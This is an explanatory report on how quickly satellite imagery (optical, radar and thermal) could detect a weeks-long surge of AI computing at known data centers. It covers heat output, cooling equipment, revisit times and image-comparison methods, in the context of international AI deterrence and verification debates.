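# How quickly satellites can spot changes at known AI data centers

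## How satellites watch an AI data center that is already known

AI data centers are buildings, often several on one campus, full of specialized chips that train AI models and run them for users. The largest are easy to find because companies announce them, local officials publish their permits, and researchers follow their construction in commercial satellite images. A government worried about a rival's AI program has probably already mapped many of the rival's biggest sites. But the map doesn't show whether something unusual has begun at one of them in the last few weeks, and the government may need to know that while the information is still useful.

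A known data center is one whose location and general purpose the watcher has already established; finding hidden ones is a different problem. Satellites are useful for watching a known site because they don't need anyone's permission, but they are slower than people tend to assume. A satellite has to pass over the site when the weather allows a good image, and then someone has to interpret the image.

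### What stands at the site

The chips sit in racks inside long halls, where the roof hides them from satellites, but nearly everything that keeps them running is easier to see. Power lines bring electricity to a substation, where transformers step the voltage down. The chips and the equipment around them eventually turn all of that electricity into heat, as the think tank IFP points out. Heat-rejection equipment (chillers, cooling towers and fans) releases the heat outdoors. Diesel generators stand in rows beside the halls in case the grid fails, and some sites have their own gas turbines.

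The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI data centers. Its *Methodology* explains that staff tell an AI data center from a warehouse by looking for cooling units, generators and a substation together. The cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, which sometimes appear as dark holes. An American substation looks like a grey slab covered in boxes and cables, but in China a building often covers it. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Stargate Abilene, the Texas campus that serves OpenAI, covers an area larger than 450 soccer fields and needs about as much electricity as the city of Seattle.

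A data center gives off considerably more heat than its chips alone. For a site built around Nvidia's GB200 systems, Epoch AI multiplies the chips' power by 1.53 for the rest of the server, 1.14 for networking and other computing equipment, and 1.4 for cooling and losses at peak. The combined factor is 2.44, so a site whose chips draw 100 megawatts would draw about 244 megawatts in total. With the factor of 1.2 that Epoch AI assumes for cooling and losses at companies like Google and Amazon, the total would be about 209 megawatts.

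Epoch AI also works in the other direction, estimating power from the cooling equipment. At a Google site in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, staff first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts. Standard Amazon buildings, which can house tens of thousands of chips, have no obvious fans outside to count.

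Counting fans at a finished site shows the most heat its cooling equipment could remove, but not how much power the site is drawing now, because an idle chiller looks much like a busy one in an ordinary photograph. Epoch AI sometimes uses video and thermal imagery from drones to determine whether a site is operating, but a rival government would object to drone flights over its territory. The name on the building may not show who uses the chips, because AI companies rent chips from cloud companies and the arrangement for any one site is often secret.

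### Why a few weeks matter

Construction is slow enough to watch without hurry. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that the sites it tracked take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power capacity. A dash is much faster: a developer spends a few weeks turning far more of its existing computing power to advancing its AI, for instance by moving chips from serving customers to training a new model or running AI systems that do AI research. This requires no construction, and how much changes outdoors depends on what the chips were doing before.

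AI companies can also make more progress in a few weeks than they used to. The evaluation group METR had access to internal data at the AI company Anthropic, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was progressing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. At that rate, a six-week dash would achieve what used to take twelve weeks, even without the dash's extra computing power. The estimate is rough, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and it covers only one company. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

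Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the strategic argument for early warning in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect that a state that sees a rival seeking sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) will sabotage the project before it succeeds. Knowing this is supposed to deter both sides. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage would escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centers. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no humans in the loop.

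This kind of deterrence only works against activity that a rival can notice in time. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the step from acceptable use of AI to a decisive advantage could be so short that the necessary monitoring and response look practically unattainable. The strategy is also circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to win inspections, but without inspections nobody can tell when to carry out the threat. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied that most projections have recursive AI improvement taking months to years to reach superintelligence, not days to weeks, which leaves plenty of time to disrupt it.

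The value of satellite monitoring depends on how long the decisive part of the push lasts, which is disputed. If it lasts days, the images will mostly be useful as a historical record. If it lasts a year, a clear image every few weeks would probably be enough. If it lasts some weeks, the speed of monitoring could determine whether a warning arrives in time.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the political scientist Arnold (2025) doubts that chips and data centers are good measures of AI progress, since algorithms can improve without any visible change to a building. He also warns that a state that misses a real push toward superintelligence may fall permanently behind, while one that mistakes a new cloud service for such a push may sabotage a harmless project and start the escalation that everyone wanted to avoid. A state therefore can't simply lower its threshold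 for an alarm to get earlier warnings, because that would make false alarms more likely.

States also need warning when another state violates an AI agreement, though this use has different requirements for satellites. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) call for signs of a violation that are both early and reliable. They put remote sensing first among the methods a state can use without the other side's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images routinely to check what states tell it about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections.

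For known sites, however, the proposals mostly rely on methods other than satellites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals by the job each one does. Six of the eight include satellite surveillance, always for finding hidden capacity. To monitor facilities already under control, the proposals use measures such as inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and devices on or beside the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six layers of verification and lists satellite images separately, among the "less robust" supplements. It also focuses on the use of thousands of AI chips for multiple months, which is slower than a dash.

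This ranking seems right for states that have signed an agreement, because power meters and inspectors inside the building reveal more than a satellite can. Even then, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), it is likely to be difficult to tell what chips are doing from external measures such as power consumption when a determined state is trying to mislead the observer. Without an agreement, the observer has no meters or inspectors and must rely on spies, intercepted signals, public records and satellites.

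### Four kinds of sensor

Medium-resolution cameras measure sunlight reflected from the ground in several visible and near-infrared bands. Their pixels are about 3 to 30 meters wide, and each one averages the light from everything inside it. The cameras need daylight and a clear sky, but they routinely cover wide strips of the Earth without anyone having to order an image. Epoch AI uses free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, whose sharpest bands have 10-meter pixels, to date land clearing and new buildings. Equipment is harder to make out. One of the Omaha fans would fill only about a quarter of a 10-meter pixel, so its light would be averaged with that of whatever stands next to it.

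High-resolution cameras also rely on reflected sunlight and need clear daylight, but their pixels are smaller than one meter. At 30 centimeters, which is about what Epoch AI wants for counting fans, the Omaha fan spans 18 pixels. The finer detail comes with a narrow view, so an operator usually has to point the satellite at a chosen place. Ordering this is called tasking. Optics limit how small the pixels can usefully be, because a telescope can't separate details smaller than roughly 1.22 × wavelength × distance ÷ mirror diameter. For green light (0.5 micrometers), a 500-kilometer orbit and a one-meter mirror, that is about 30 centimeters.

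A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) satellite sends microwave pulses at the ground and records the echoes, so it doesn't need daylight. The waves are typically a few centimeters long, thousands of times the size of a cloud droplet, so they pass through cloud almost undisturbed. At such wavelengths, a small antenna would normally produce a very blurred image. To sharpen it, the satellite records echoes along a stretch of its orbit, and a computer combines them as if one very long antenna had received them all. Pixels range from tens of meters to well under one meter across. A pixel's brightness depends on the shape, roughness and material of the surface, and metal corners look especially bright. Radar images don't show color or temperature, and reading them takes practice.

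Thermal infrared sensors measure the radiation that warm surfaces give off. The wavelength at which a surface radiates most strongly is about 2,898 micrometers divided by its temperature in kelvins. For a roof at 300 kelvins (27 °C), that is 9.7 micrometers, in the long-wave band. A metal exhaust at 700 kelvins peaks near 4.1 micrometers, in the mid-wave band. These sensors work at night, often better than by day because the sun isn't heating the roofs, but ordinary cloud blocks them. Their images are also coarse. By the telescope formula, a one-meter mirror that can separate details 30 centimeters apart in green light can only separate details about 6 meters apart at 10 micrometers. Pixels range from a few meters on specialized commercial satellites to 100 meters on the public Landsat satellites. Of the four sensor types, only thermal infrared responds directly to the heat from a working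 data center, which is why Wasil and colleagues call it particularly promising. But it measures only the warmth of surfaces, and estimating megawatts from that takes a good deal of modeling. Wasil and colleagues also note that an operator could pump the heat into a large body of water.

### From a change on the ground to a warning

If a dash changes something outdoors, the first delay is the wait for a satellite to pass. The revisit interval is the time between one chance to image a place and the next. For a change that starts at a random moment, the wait is half that interval on average.

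The pass then has to produce a usable image. Cloud is the main obstacle for cameras and thermal sensors, and each pass lost to it extends the wait until the satellite's next pass. If a satellite passes every five days, two cloudy passes in a row add ten days. Radar mostly avoids this delay.

The satellite stores the image until a ground station or a relay comes within range. The supplier then processes the image and sends it to the user. Delivery latency, the time from taking the image to its arrival, is often a matter of hours.

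A person or, more likely, software then compares the image with the baseline, the record of how the site normally looks and varies. This comparison can miss a change without anyone realizing it if the change is still small or the site varies a lot. The wait for a clear image then starts over with the next pass.

An analyst reviews each flagged image and has to rule out routine explanations, such as cooling equipment working harder in a heat wave, a generator test, or a new hall opening for ordinary customers. One image is rarely enough to do this, so the analyst asks for confirmation, preferably from another kind of sensor. This repeats the first half of the chain, because someone has to task a satellite and then wait again for a pass, for clear skies (unless the second sensor is a radar) and for delivery.

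Time to warning runs from the start of a change on the ground to an analyst's judgment that the change matters. It is easy to confuse with revisit time and delivery time, the two shorter figures that suppliers advertise. A constellation with daily revisits and three-hour delivery could still have a time to warning of three weeks if clouds persisted and the first signs were faint. The customer can buy more passes and faster delivery, but the confirming image is harder to skip when the next step might be an attack on someone else's data center.

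## What a weeks-long dash would change at a finished data center

A satellite can warn of a dash only if the dash changes something outdoors. A finished site may change very little, because the halls, the power lines and most of the chips are already there. Extra heat is the most likely sign, but recent measurements suggest that a busy site's heat output has less room to jump than one might expect.

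### How much room a busy site has

Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, combined readings from Brookhaven National Laboratory with public benchmark results for servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each. An idle server drew 1.8 kilowatts. The heaviest jobs, which trained large language models, averaged about 7.7 kilowatts per server. A stress test that pushed every processor to its limit drew 8.4 kilowatts. Nvidia rates the server at 10.2 kilowatts, but the highest reading in any job was 8.76.

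The Brookhaven readings come from *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024), which reports an average chip load of 93% during one language-model job. The server had little spare capacity during that job.

Power draw varies more for a single chip than for a whole server. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports that an H100 drew 72.5 watts when idle and 696 watts under stress, close to its 700-watt rating. An idle chip therefore gives off about a tenth of its full heat, while an idle server gives off about a fifth, presumably because its fans, memory and other parts keep running.

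Serving customers usually takes less power than training, since requests arrive in bursts and the chips sit idle in between. Vercellino and colleagues cite a finding by Patel and colleagues that training left only about 3% of the available power unused at its peaks, while serving left about 21%. But when a company gives its models a large batch of work all at once, rather than serving requests as customers send them, Vercellino and colleagues expect the chips to run close to their maximum. A dash could easily work this way, because AI systems that do research for their own developer don't depend on customer requests.

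The public evidence is thinner for whole sites. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60–80% of capacity and attributes the gap to idle time and maintenance. Operators have good reason to close this gap. Patel and colleagues designed a system that raises a serving cluster's effective capacity by about 30% without increasing its power supply. At a site that used such a system, a developer couldn't switch every chip to training at full power, because the site would reach its power limit first.

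### Chips that switch from customers to training

The hardest dash to see is one in which the developer reassigns chips from customers to its researchers while the load stays the same. The heat doesn't change, so a thermal sensor would not detect the dash. Cameras and radar wouldn't either, even if a government got a perfect image of the site every day for six weeks.

Training does have an electrical signature, because thousands of chips compute in step and then pause together to exchange results, which makes their power draw jump up and down. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives representative figures for H100s. Each chip draws 700 watts while computing and about 100 while waiting. Including losses in the power supply, the draw from the grid swings by 667 watts per chip, repeating every one to ten seconds. For 100,000 chips in step, the swing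 is 66.7 megawatts.

A meter on the power line would easily detect this, but the fans outside don't respond to it because the coolant evens it out. In one second, 66.7 megawatts would warm 1,000 tonnes of water by less than 0.02 °C. A single satellite image couldn't capture a cycle of several seconds anyway.

A slower change might be detectable from outside the building. User demand rises and falls over the day, while a training job runs through the night, so a site that used to cool off at night might stop doing so. This could show on the first night, but an observer would need thermal images from several hours of the day, both before and after the switch to training, to notice it. The change may also be tiny, since Koopmanschap and Barten describe data center load in general as high, continuous and nearly flat over the day. A cloud company that sells its quiet hours at a discount for batch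 work would also flatten the daily cycle, for purely commercial reasons.

### The same chips working harder

Suppose a site has 200 megawatts of installed computing, a little less than the 237 megawatts that Epoch AI estimates for Google's Omaha data center. If the load rises from 65% to 90%, the computing draws 180 megawatts instead of 130, and the site has to get rid of 50 megawatts more heat.

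The cooling equipment also needs more electricity. Operators measure this overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the whole facility's electricity use divided by that of the computing equipment. Newkirk and colleagues note that the overhead grows in proportion to the computing load if nothing else changes. The additional 50 megawatts of computing would add 4.5 megawatts of overhead at Google's 2025 average PUE of 1.09, or 20 megawatts at Epoch AI's peak factor of 1.4.

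Fifty megawatts is a generous estimate, though. If the 200 megawatts is the sum of the manufacturer's ratings, and the servers behave like the H100 machines, heavy training would level off at about 76% of that, or 153 megawatts, so the increase would be 23 megawatts. A site already at 80% load would add only 20 megawatts by going to 90%. The increase would reach 50 megawatts only if the site had been running well below capacity and its machines could really draw the stated capacity.

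The heat gets outdoors quickly. Vercellino and colleagues measured a start-up phase of about three minutes in several fine-tuning jobs, which give an existing model further training. The coolant would then carry the heat to the outdoor equipment within minutes, or perhaps an hour at a site with a lot of water in its pipes. After that, the extra heat lasts as long as the dash does. Nearly all of the delay before a warning therefore comes from the observer.

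At an air-cooled site, fans blow outdoor air past hot coils. The heat removed equals the airflow times the rise in the air's temperature times the air's heat capacity (about 1.2 kilojoules per cubic meter per degree). If the exhaust is 10 °C warmer than the intake, removing 130 megawatts takes about 10,800 cubic meters of air per second. To remove 180 megawatts with the exhaust at the same temperature, the fans must move 38% more air, about 15,000 cubic meters per second. If the fans don't speed up, the exhaust will be 13.8 °C warmer than the intake. A real control system might do some of both, or start up spare units.

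Warm weather has the same effects. How much heat a coil gives up depends on how much hotter it is than the air. With coils at 45 °C and air at 20 °C, the difference is 25 degrees. If the air warms to 27 °C, the difference shrinks to 18 degrees, and the fans have to move about 39% more air to remove the same heat. An ordinary warm afternoon can therefore increase airflow about as much as the entire jump from 130 to 180 megawatts. If the fans run at a fixed speed, a day that is 4 degrees warmer raises the exhaust temperature by 4 degrees, slightly more than the extra computing would. An analyst can correct for the weather, but only with good local records of air temperature and a baseline that covers similar days.

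Cooling towers also make the change harder to see, because they remove most of their heat by evaporating water. If evaporation carried off all the extra 50 megawatts, the towers would release about 1,800 more tonnes of water vapor a day without getting much warmer. Whether any of this vapor shows as steam depends heavily on the weather.

Thermal infrared is the natural sensor for detecting this kind of dash, and radar would not help. The thermal-imaging company SatVu claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that the heat from chillers and substations shifts with workload, but its examples are sites starting up, a much bigger change than going from 65% to 90%. High-resolution photographs sometimes contain colored artifacts that reveal turning fans, but *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study from the Federation of American Scientists, points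 out that analysts can't determine how fast a cooling tower's fans are spinning.

Even if an analyst could measure the load perfectly, a rise of 50 megawatts could have many innocent explanations, such as a popular new product or part of the site coming back from maintenance. Scher and Thiergart warn that an inspector can learn little from measuring a data center's total power or heat if power-hungry work unrelated to AI is going on in the same building. Trouble on the grid can also produce misleading images. Vercellino and colleagues describe an event in 2024 when 1.5 gigawatts of data center load in Virginia dropped off the grid within 82 seconds after a fault on a power line. When a site switches to its own generators in such an emergency, their exhausts heat up even though the chips' workload hasn't changed.

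### New chips in existing halls

A developer that wants more computing quickly can also put new chips into halls that already have power and cooling. Outdoors, this shows up as deliveries, then as more heat once the chips are running.

Satellites can easily miss the deliveries. A rack of 72 Nvidia B200 chips draws roughly 130 kilowatts, so 50 megawatts of new computing would be 300 to 400 racks. At ten racks to a truck, that's 30 to 40 truckloads, or about two a day over three weeks. A high-resolution camera can see a truck at a loading dock, but only if the satellite passes while the truck is there, and the image won't show whether the truck is carrying AI chips or spare parts. Still, deliveries can be spotted earlier than heat, because they come days or weeks before the new chips start running.

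The watcher can at least put a limit on how much a hall will hold. The Federation of American Scientists suggests estimating the number of rack rows from old images taken during construction, before the roof covers the foundations. The power supply sets another limit. At the Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates, plans call for 20 halls of 5 megawatts each, so filling one empty hall would add 5 megawatts of heat, a tenth of the increase in the worked example.

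If the new chips replace old ones, the site may give off no extra heat. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement of about 1.6 times a year in computing per watt. At that rate, chips two years newer would do about 2.6 times as much work with the same electricity. A developer probably couldn't refit a whole 200-megawatt site within a few weeks, but it could refit some of the halls, and the thermal images would look the same afterward. Data centers also replace their hardware routinely, so trucks arriving at the site are weak evidence of a dash on their own.

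### New cooling units and generators

If the new load is more than the existing equipment can handle, the developer has to install more of it outdoors. This is the easiest kind of change to see, but also the least likely within a few weeks.

A row of new air-cooled chillers on a concrete pad would be hard to hide from a high-resolution camera. Koopmanschap and Barten describe these chillers as long boxes that each handle a few hundred refrigeration tons. A ton is about 3.5 kilowatts, so a 300-ton chiller removes about one megawatt of heat, and removing 50 megawatts would take almost 50 of them. A cooling tower can remove much more. The seven towers that Epoch AI counted on one building in Omaha each remove about 30 megawatts, so two more like them would be enough for the same 50 megawatts.

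Chillers of this kind also cool hospitals and supermarkets, so they are poor evidence in a search for hidden data centers, but at a known site their purpose is clear. Backup generators are narrower boxes without fans on top. Supplying 50 megawatts would take 20 generators at a typical 2.5 megawatts each.

Epoch AI has the most detailed public method for turning such equipment into megawatts. Its staff fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which relates the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and its floor area to the heat it can remove. Two formulas then give the power:

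*computing power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

*total facility power = computing power × peak PUE*

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling units must also remove. Peak PUE is the factor for cooling and losses at peak, usually 1.2 or 1.4. It tends to be slightly higher than the yearly average because cooling takes more power on hot days.

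According to Epoch AI, 80% of its estimates of computing power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the model gives 200 megawatts, the real figure is probably between about 143 and 280. Based on product specifications, a unit's capacity could be as much as twice or half the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs it, but Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice. In two cases it obtained the true cooling capacity, and its estimates were almost perfect. Where it could compare the model's result with another estimate, such as one based on the number of chips, the result was between 77% and 118% of that estimate. These checks are slightly weaker evidence than they seem, because Epoch AI used the same reference data to tune the model.

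The bigger problem for spotting a dash is that a site's capacity stays the same when its load rises from 65% to 90%. Even if the method measured load, an error of tens of megawatts would hide most of the increase.

If 50 chillers appear at a site that already has 200 of the same model, its cooling capacity has grown by 25%. An analyst can be sure of this percentage without knowing the capacity of one chiller, because that capacity cancels out of the ratio. Converting the increase to megawatts does require the capacity per chiller, so any error in that figure carries over to the result.

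New cooling units are more likely to be a sign of a dash some months away than of one that has just begun. Vercellino and colleagues list equipment lead times among the planning problems that play out over years. For a dash of a few weeks, the units would have to be in storage already or come from a rental company, as the temporary gas turbines at xAI's Memphis site did. New units also arrive routinely for ordinary reasons. Epoch AI projects that Google's Omaha site will grow from 237 to 395 megawatts of computing by the third quarter of 2028, so new cooling equipment there would be no cause for alarm unless it came well ahead of schedule.

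### Cars, guards and fences

A dash might bring more technicians to the site, or more guards if the developer fears theft or sabotage. Their cars would appear on the first day, and new fences and gates within days or weeks. An analyst can count cars in a 50-centimeter image, where each covers roughly nine by four pixels, but not in a 10-meter image, where one pixel is bigger than two cars side by side.

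A car count can be hard to interpret. Epoch AI took cars at the entrances, together with the colored artifacts on many fans, as strong evidence that two buildings at *Meta Eagle Mountain* were operating. That's reasonable for judging whether a building is in use at all. But the Federation of American Scientists says that vehicles aren't a significant indicator of activity by themselves, since they only suggest that staff are present. At a site that is still growing, contractors could easily outnumber everyone else. An October 2025 image of xAI's Colossus site in Memphis showed a large lot full of cars next to an unpaved lot with what were probably storage containers, although the data center was already running.

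The people most involved in a dash may not be at the data center. Researchers can start a training job from an office in another city, and the chips don't need more staff on site just because the work has become more important. New fences can also have ordinary explanations, such as local protests, an insurer's demand, or a new customer with strict rules. A change in security might strengthen a case already based on heat or new equipment, but acting on it alone would be reckless.

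### What ordinary photographs can settle

The Federation of American Scientists tested daylight images on two sites. At Ajman, it compared a handful of mostly free images with announcements by the developer, Khazna, and the images were the more accurate guide to progress. Khazna said on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before confirmed this. On April 21, 2025, the company reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 showed that workers hadn't finished the foundations, and the steel seemed to be nearing completion only around August. Khazna had originally promised to start operating by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 for the first phase.

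The other site was Colossus, where the study identified the equipment around a working data center. There were three substations outside, and the local utility had given capacities of 8 and 150 megawatts for two of them. The third was about as big as the 150-megawatt one, so the study inferred that it could also supply about 150 megawatts, which matched the utility's plans for the site. Epoch AI's cooling model gave a range of roughly 200 to 500 megawatts for the whole site, compared with a published expectation of 300.

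The study concludes that daylight images are generally better for tracking construction than ongoing activity. One reason is that recent images are harder to get than old ones, which is a problem for researchers without much money. In the Ajman case, the high-resolution images from November 2024 and April 2025 are 138 days apart, more than three times the length of a six-week dash. But a government can order its own images, and the few thousand dollars that a new one may cost wouldn't deter it. The other reason, which applies to everyone, is that far fewer large changes happen outdoors once a data center is complete, no matter how often it is photographed.

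Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing power and AI policy, raised a broader doubt in late 2024. According to the study, they argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power because it's hard to tell from them how many chips a data center holds, which type they are, and how much power they use. The study agrees that a camera can't see the chips, but argues that images are still valuable for independently checking visible equipment and construction, and for making broad estimates of capacity.

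Both sides seem to be right, since they are talking about different things. Construction and capacity matter a great deal to someone who wants to know how much computing a country will have next year. But a dash can leave both unchanged while altering what Heim and Pilz say is hard to see. Knowing the site helps with part of their objection, because the watcher may already have a good estimate of the number and type of chips from company statements, permits or spies, and can keep it up to date. Power consumption is harder, because last month's figure is a poor guide to today's. The fans in daylight photographs offer at best a hint of it, and the study suggests trying thermal infrared next.

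## Keeping a daily watch with medium-resolution images

Daylight photographs are better at showing new equipment than increased chip use, and new equipment could arrive on any day. Medium-resolution images are the easiest way to watch for it because nobody has to order them. Archives of these images go back years, so they also provide a baseline for comparison.

### How a fleet photographs all land each morning

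The American company Planet operates a fleet of small satellites called Doves, each 10 by 10 by 30 centimeters, and sells their images under the name PlanetScope. Each Dove orbits about 500 kilometers up, passing near both poles, and completes an orbit in roughly 90 minutes. In that time the Earth turns 22.5 degrees, so the Dove's next track crosses the equator about 2,500 kilometers west of the last one. A current Dove photographs a strip 32.5 kilometers wide, so filling the gap between two tracks takes about 77 Doves, spaced along the orbit so that their strips lie side by side. Planet needs more than that in practice because the strips have to overlap and satellites fail. It first covered nearly all land daily in 2017, the year it launched 136 Doves in two batches.

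The passes cluster in mid-morning because the orbit is tilted about 98 degrees from the equator. The pull of the Earth's equatorial bulge turns an orbit at that tilt by about one degree a day, matching the Earth's movement around the sun. A satellite in this sun-synchronous orbit therefore crosses the equator at the same solar time every day. Operators prefer mid-morning because the light is good and afternoon clouds haven't built up yet. Planet's *Technical Specification Surface Reflectance* (2024) gives crossing times between 9:30 and 11:30 a.m. Sentinel-2 and Landsat, the main public alternatives, also pass in mid-morning.

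Shadows fall in much the same direction each day, which makes images easier to compare. But a truck that arrives at two in the afternoon and leaves by five will not appear in any of them, however many Doves are in orbit. An operator who knows when the satellites pass could also keep new equipment under cover until the afternoon. In the far north, the Doves can't photograph sites in midwinter, because they only take images where the sun is more than 10 degrees above the horizon. The midwinter sun never gets that high north of about 57 degrees latitude, which includes Norway, Finland and most of Sweden.

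### PlanetScope, Sentinel-2 and Landsat

| | PlanetScope | Sentinel-2 | Landsat 8 and 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel size | 3 m | 10 m in the sharpest bands | 30 m |
| Revisit interval | about a day | 5 days with two satellites | 8 days with both satellites |
| Cost | paid | free | free |
| Usual publication delay | within a day | about 4 hours | 4–6 hours |

Planet resamples PlanetScope images to 3-meter pixels, but the true spacing is 3.7 to 4.2 meters, depending on the satellite and its altitude, according to Planet's specification. Only four of Sentinel-2's 13 bands have 10-meter pixels, according to *Toward Seasonal Guidelines for Robust Deep-Learning Sentinel-2 Building Detection* (2026), and the rest have 20- or 60-meter pixels.

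The free images reach users surprisingly fast. The Copernicus Data Space Ecosystem, which distributes Sentinel-2 images for the European Union, measured an average delay of 3 hours and 57 minutes in the last three months of 2024. August and September of that year were worse, at 10.9 and 14.2 hours. USGS's *Landsat Collection 2 Generation Timeline*, from the US Geological Survey, gives 4 to 6 hours for basic Landsat images. Versions corrected for the atmosphere take three days for Landsat 9 and 4 to 11 days for Landsat 8. Planet's goal is to publish within a day, as Ackerman (2024) says in *What Is Expected Total Time From Capture to Availability for PSScene Imagery?*

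For a six-week rush, a few hours of publication delay matter little compared with the five or eight days between satellite passes. Customers pay Planet for more frequent images and smaller pixels. Some American users don't have to pay, because NASA buys Planet's images and can share them with federal employees, contractors and government-funded researchers.

The public services won't catch up soon. Europe has kept an extra satellite, Sentinel-2A, working alongside the usual pair, but ESA's *Sentinel-2A Extension Campaign* runs only until December 31, 2026. In June 2025 the Congressional Research Service (2025) described plans for a new Landsat constellation with a six-day revisit, but USGS's *Landsat 10* now describes a mission due in 2031, with sharper 10-meter pixels and an 18-day revisit. Free services can also be interrupted. ESA's *Copernicus Sentinel-2A and Sentinel-2C Data Production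 Interruption on 7 May 2026* (2026) reports that a fire at a Dutch data center halted the publication of images from two of the Sentinel-2 satellites, although the images themselves were safe.

Planet said in October 2024 that its fleet had more than 180 satellites. *From Forest to Future Capital* (2026), a study of construction at Indonesia's planned capital, gives the same figure, but it isn't an independent count. Planet has announced a successor fleet called Owl, with pixels of about one meter. The sharper images would help considerably at a data center, but for now a daily watch depends on the Doves.

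### How often the images really come

The best independent measurement of how often the Doves image the same place is a few years old. In *A global analysis of the temporal availability of PlanetScope high spatial resolution multi-spectral imagery*, Roy, Huang and colleagues (2021) examined all 175.8 million publicly available PlanetScope images from December 2019 through November 2020, with between 100 and 133 satellites contributing each month. They calculated the average time between images at each of 4.7 million points, spaced 5.6 kilometers apart across the world's land. The median of those averages was 30.3 hours. About 9% of the points had no images, but most of these were in the interior of Greenland and Antarctica, where data centers are unlikely to be built.

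The 30.3-hour figure is an average of many one-day gaps, some longer ones, and some very short ones when two Doves pass on the same morning. It is not a typical gap, since the passes come at about the same time each morning. In February 2021, for example, PlanetScope images of one Indian valley were only 27 minutes apart, according to NASA (2022). Such short gaps lower the average but do little to shorten the wait for an image of a new change. If two Doves passed half an hour apart every second morning, the average gap would be 24 hours, but the next image would come an average of 23.5 hours after a change that began at a random moment, compared with 12 hours if the passes were evenly spaced.

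Cloud also distorts the figure. Planet's software places an image on the map by matching landmarks in it to older reference images, and at the time Planet withheld images in which cloud or featureless ground made this impossible. The satellites therefore passed more often than Planet published images. But many of the published images were partly cloudy, so clear views of any one site came less often than every 30 hours.

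Since then, Planet has replaced the older Doves with SuperDoves, which photograph a wider strip, and by its own count the fleet has grown. In July 2023 Planet also began publishing images that its software can't place precisely, marking them as previews. It attributes about 95% of these failures to cloud. A repeat of the study today would therefore probably find a shorter interval, but partly because it would include more cloudy images.

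The number of usable images matters more to a watcher. For *Enhancing Environmental Enforcement with Near Real-Time Monitoring*, Chugg, Anderson and colleagues (2021) collected PlanetScope images of 1,513 large livestock farms in Indiana for all of 2019. After they discarded images that were less than 95% clear or had too many missing pixels, about 96 remained per farm, or one every 3.8 days, with fewer in winter. At that rate, a watcher would get about 11 usable images of a six-week dash. Today's larger fleet should provide somewhat more, but Indiana would still have fewer usable images in winter.

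Sentinel-2 depends even more on the local climate. According to eoPortal's *Copernicus Sentinel-2*, the mission's aim was a cloud-free product every 15 to 30 days over Europe and Africa, even though the satellites revisit every five days. That could mean only one or two cloud-free products during a six-week dash.

### What shows up in a 3-meter or 10-meter pixel

Suppose a developer installs 50 air-cooled chillers, enough for the extra 50 megawatts in the earlier example, on a new concrete pad of 100 by 40 meters. The pad would cover about 440 PlanetScope pixels, 40 Sentinel-2 pixels, or four or five Landsat pixels. In a PlanetScope image, an analyst could see its outline and probably tell that something stood on it. In a Sentinel-2 image, it would be a pale patch where grass used to be. The change would be much fainter if the pad replaced gravel of a similar color.

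A long row of generators and a field turned into a storage yard would also show up, though the generators would look like a stripe rather than separate machines. A large steam plume from a group of cooling towers might appear as a white smear on a cold, humid morning.

Each of the 5.5-meter fans in Omaha would span only about one and a half of PlanetScope's true pixels, too few to count the fans. Parked cars blur into the asphalt around them. As with any other daylight image, load isn't visible.

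Moving vehicles are a partial exception. A Dove records its color bands at slightly different moments, so a moving car appears in a slightly different place in each band and leaves a small colored streak. *Vehicle Vectors and Traffic Patterns from Planet Imagery* (2024) used PlanetScope images to count moving cars and trucks across 280 square kilometers of Khartoum over two and a half months in 2023. The daily counts changed noticeably in mid-April, when civil war broke out. But those counts covered a whole city's traffic. If a data center receives two extra trucks a day, a Dove is very unlikely to pass while one of them is moving on the access road.

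### How software compares the images

An analyst with a handful of sites could look at each new image. Checking dozens of sites gets tedious, and people are bad at noticing slow changes, so it makes sense to have software compare the images first.

The software can't just subtract yesterday's image from today's. Grass turns brown, snow falls, and shadows lengthen in autumn. A common solution is to predict how bright each pixel should be on a given day of the year, using past clear images:

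*expected brightness on day t = a + b × cos(2πt ÷ 365) + c × sin(2πt ÷ 365)*

Here *a* is the pixel's yearly average, while *b* and *c* set the size and timing of its seasonal swing. The software then subtracts this baseline from the new observation and divides by the pixel's usual scatter:

*score = (observed brightness − expected brightness) ÷ usual scatter*

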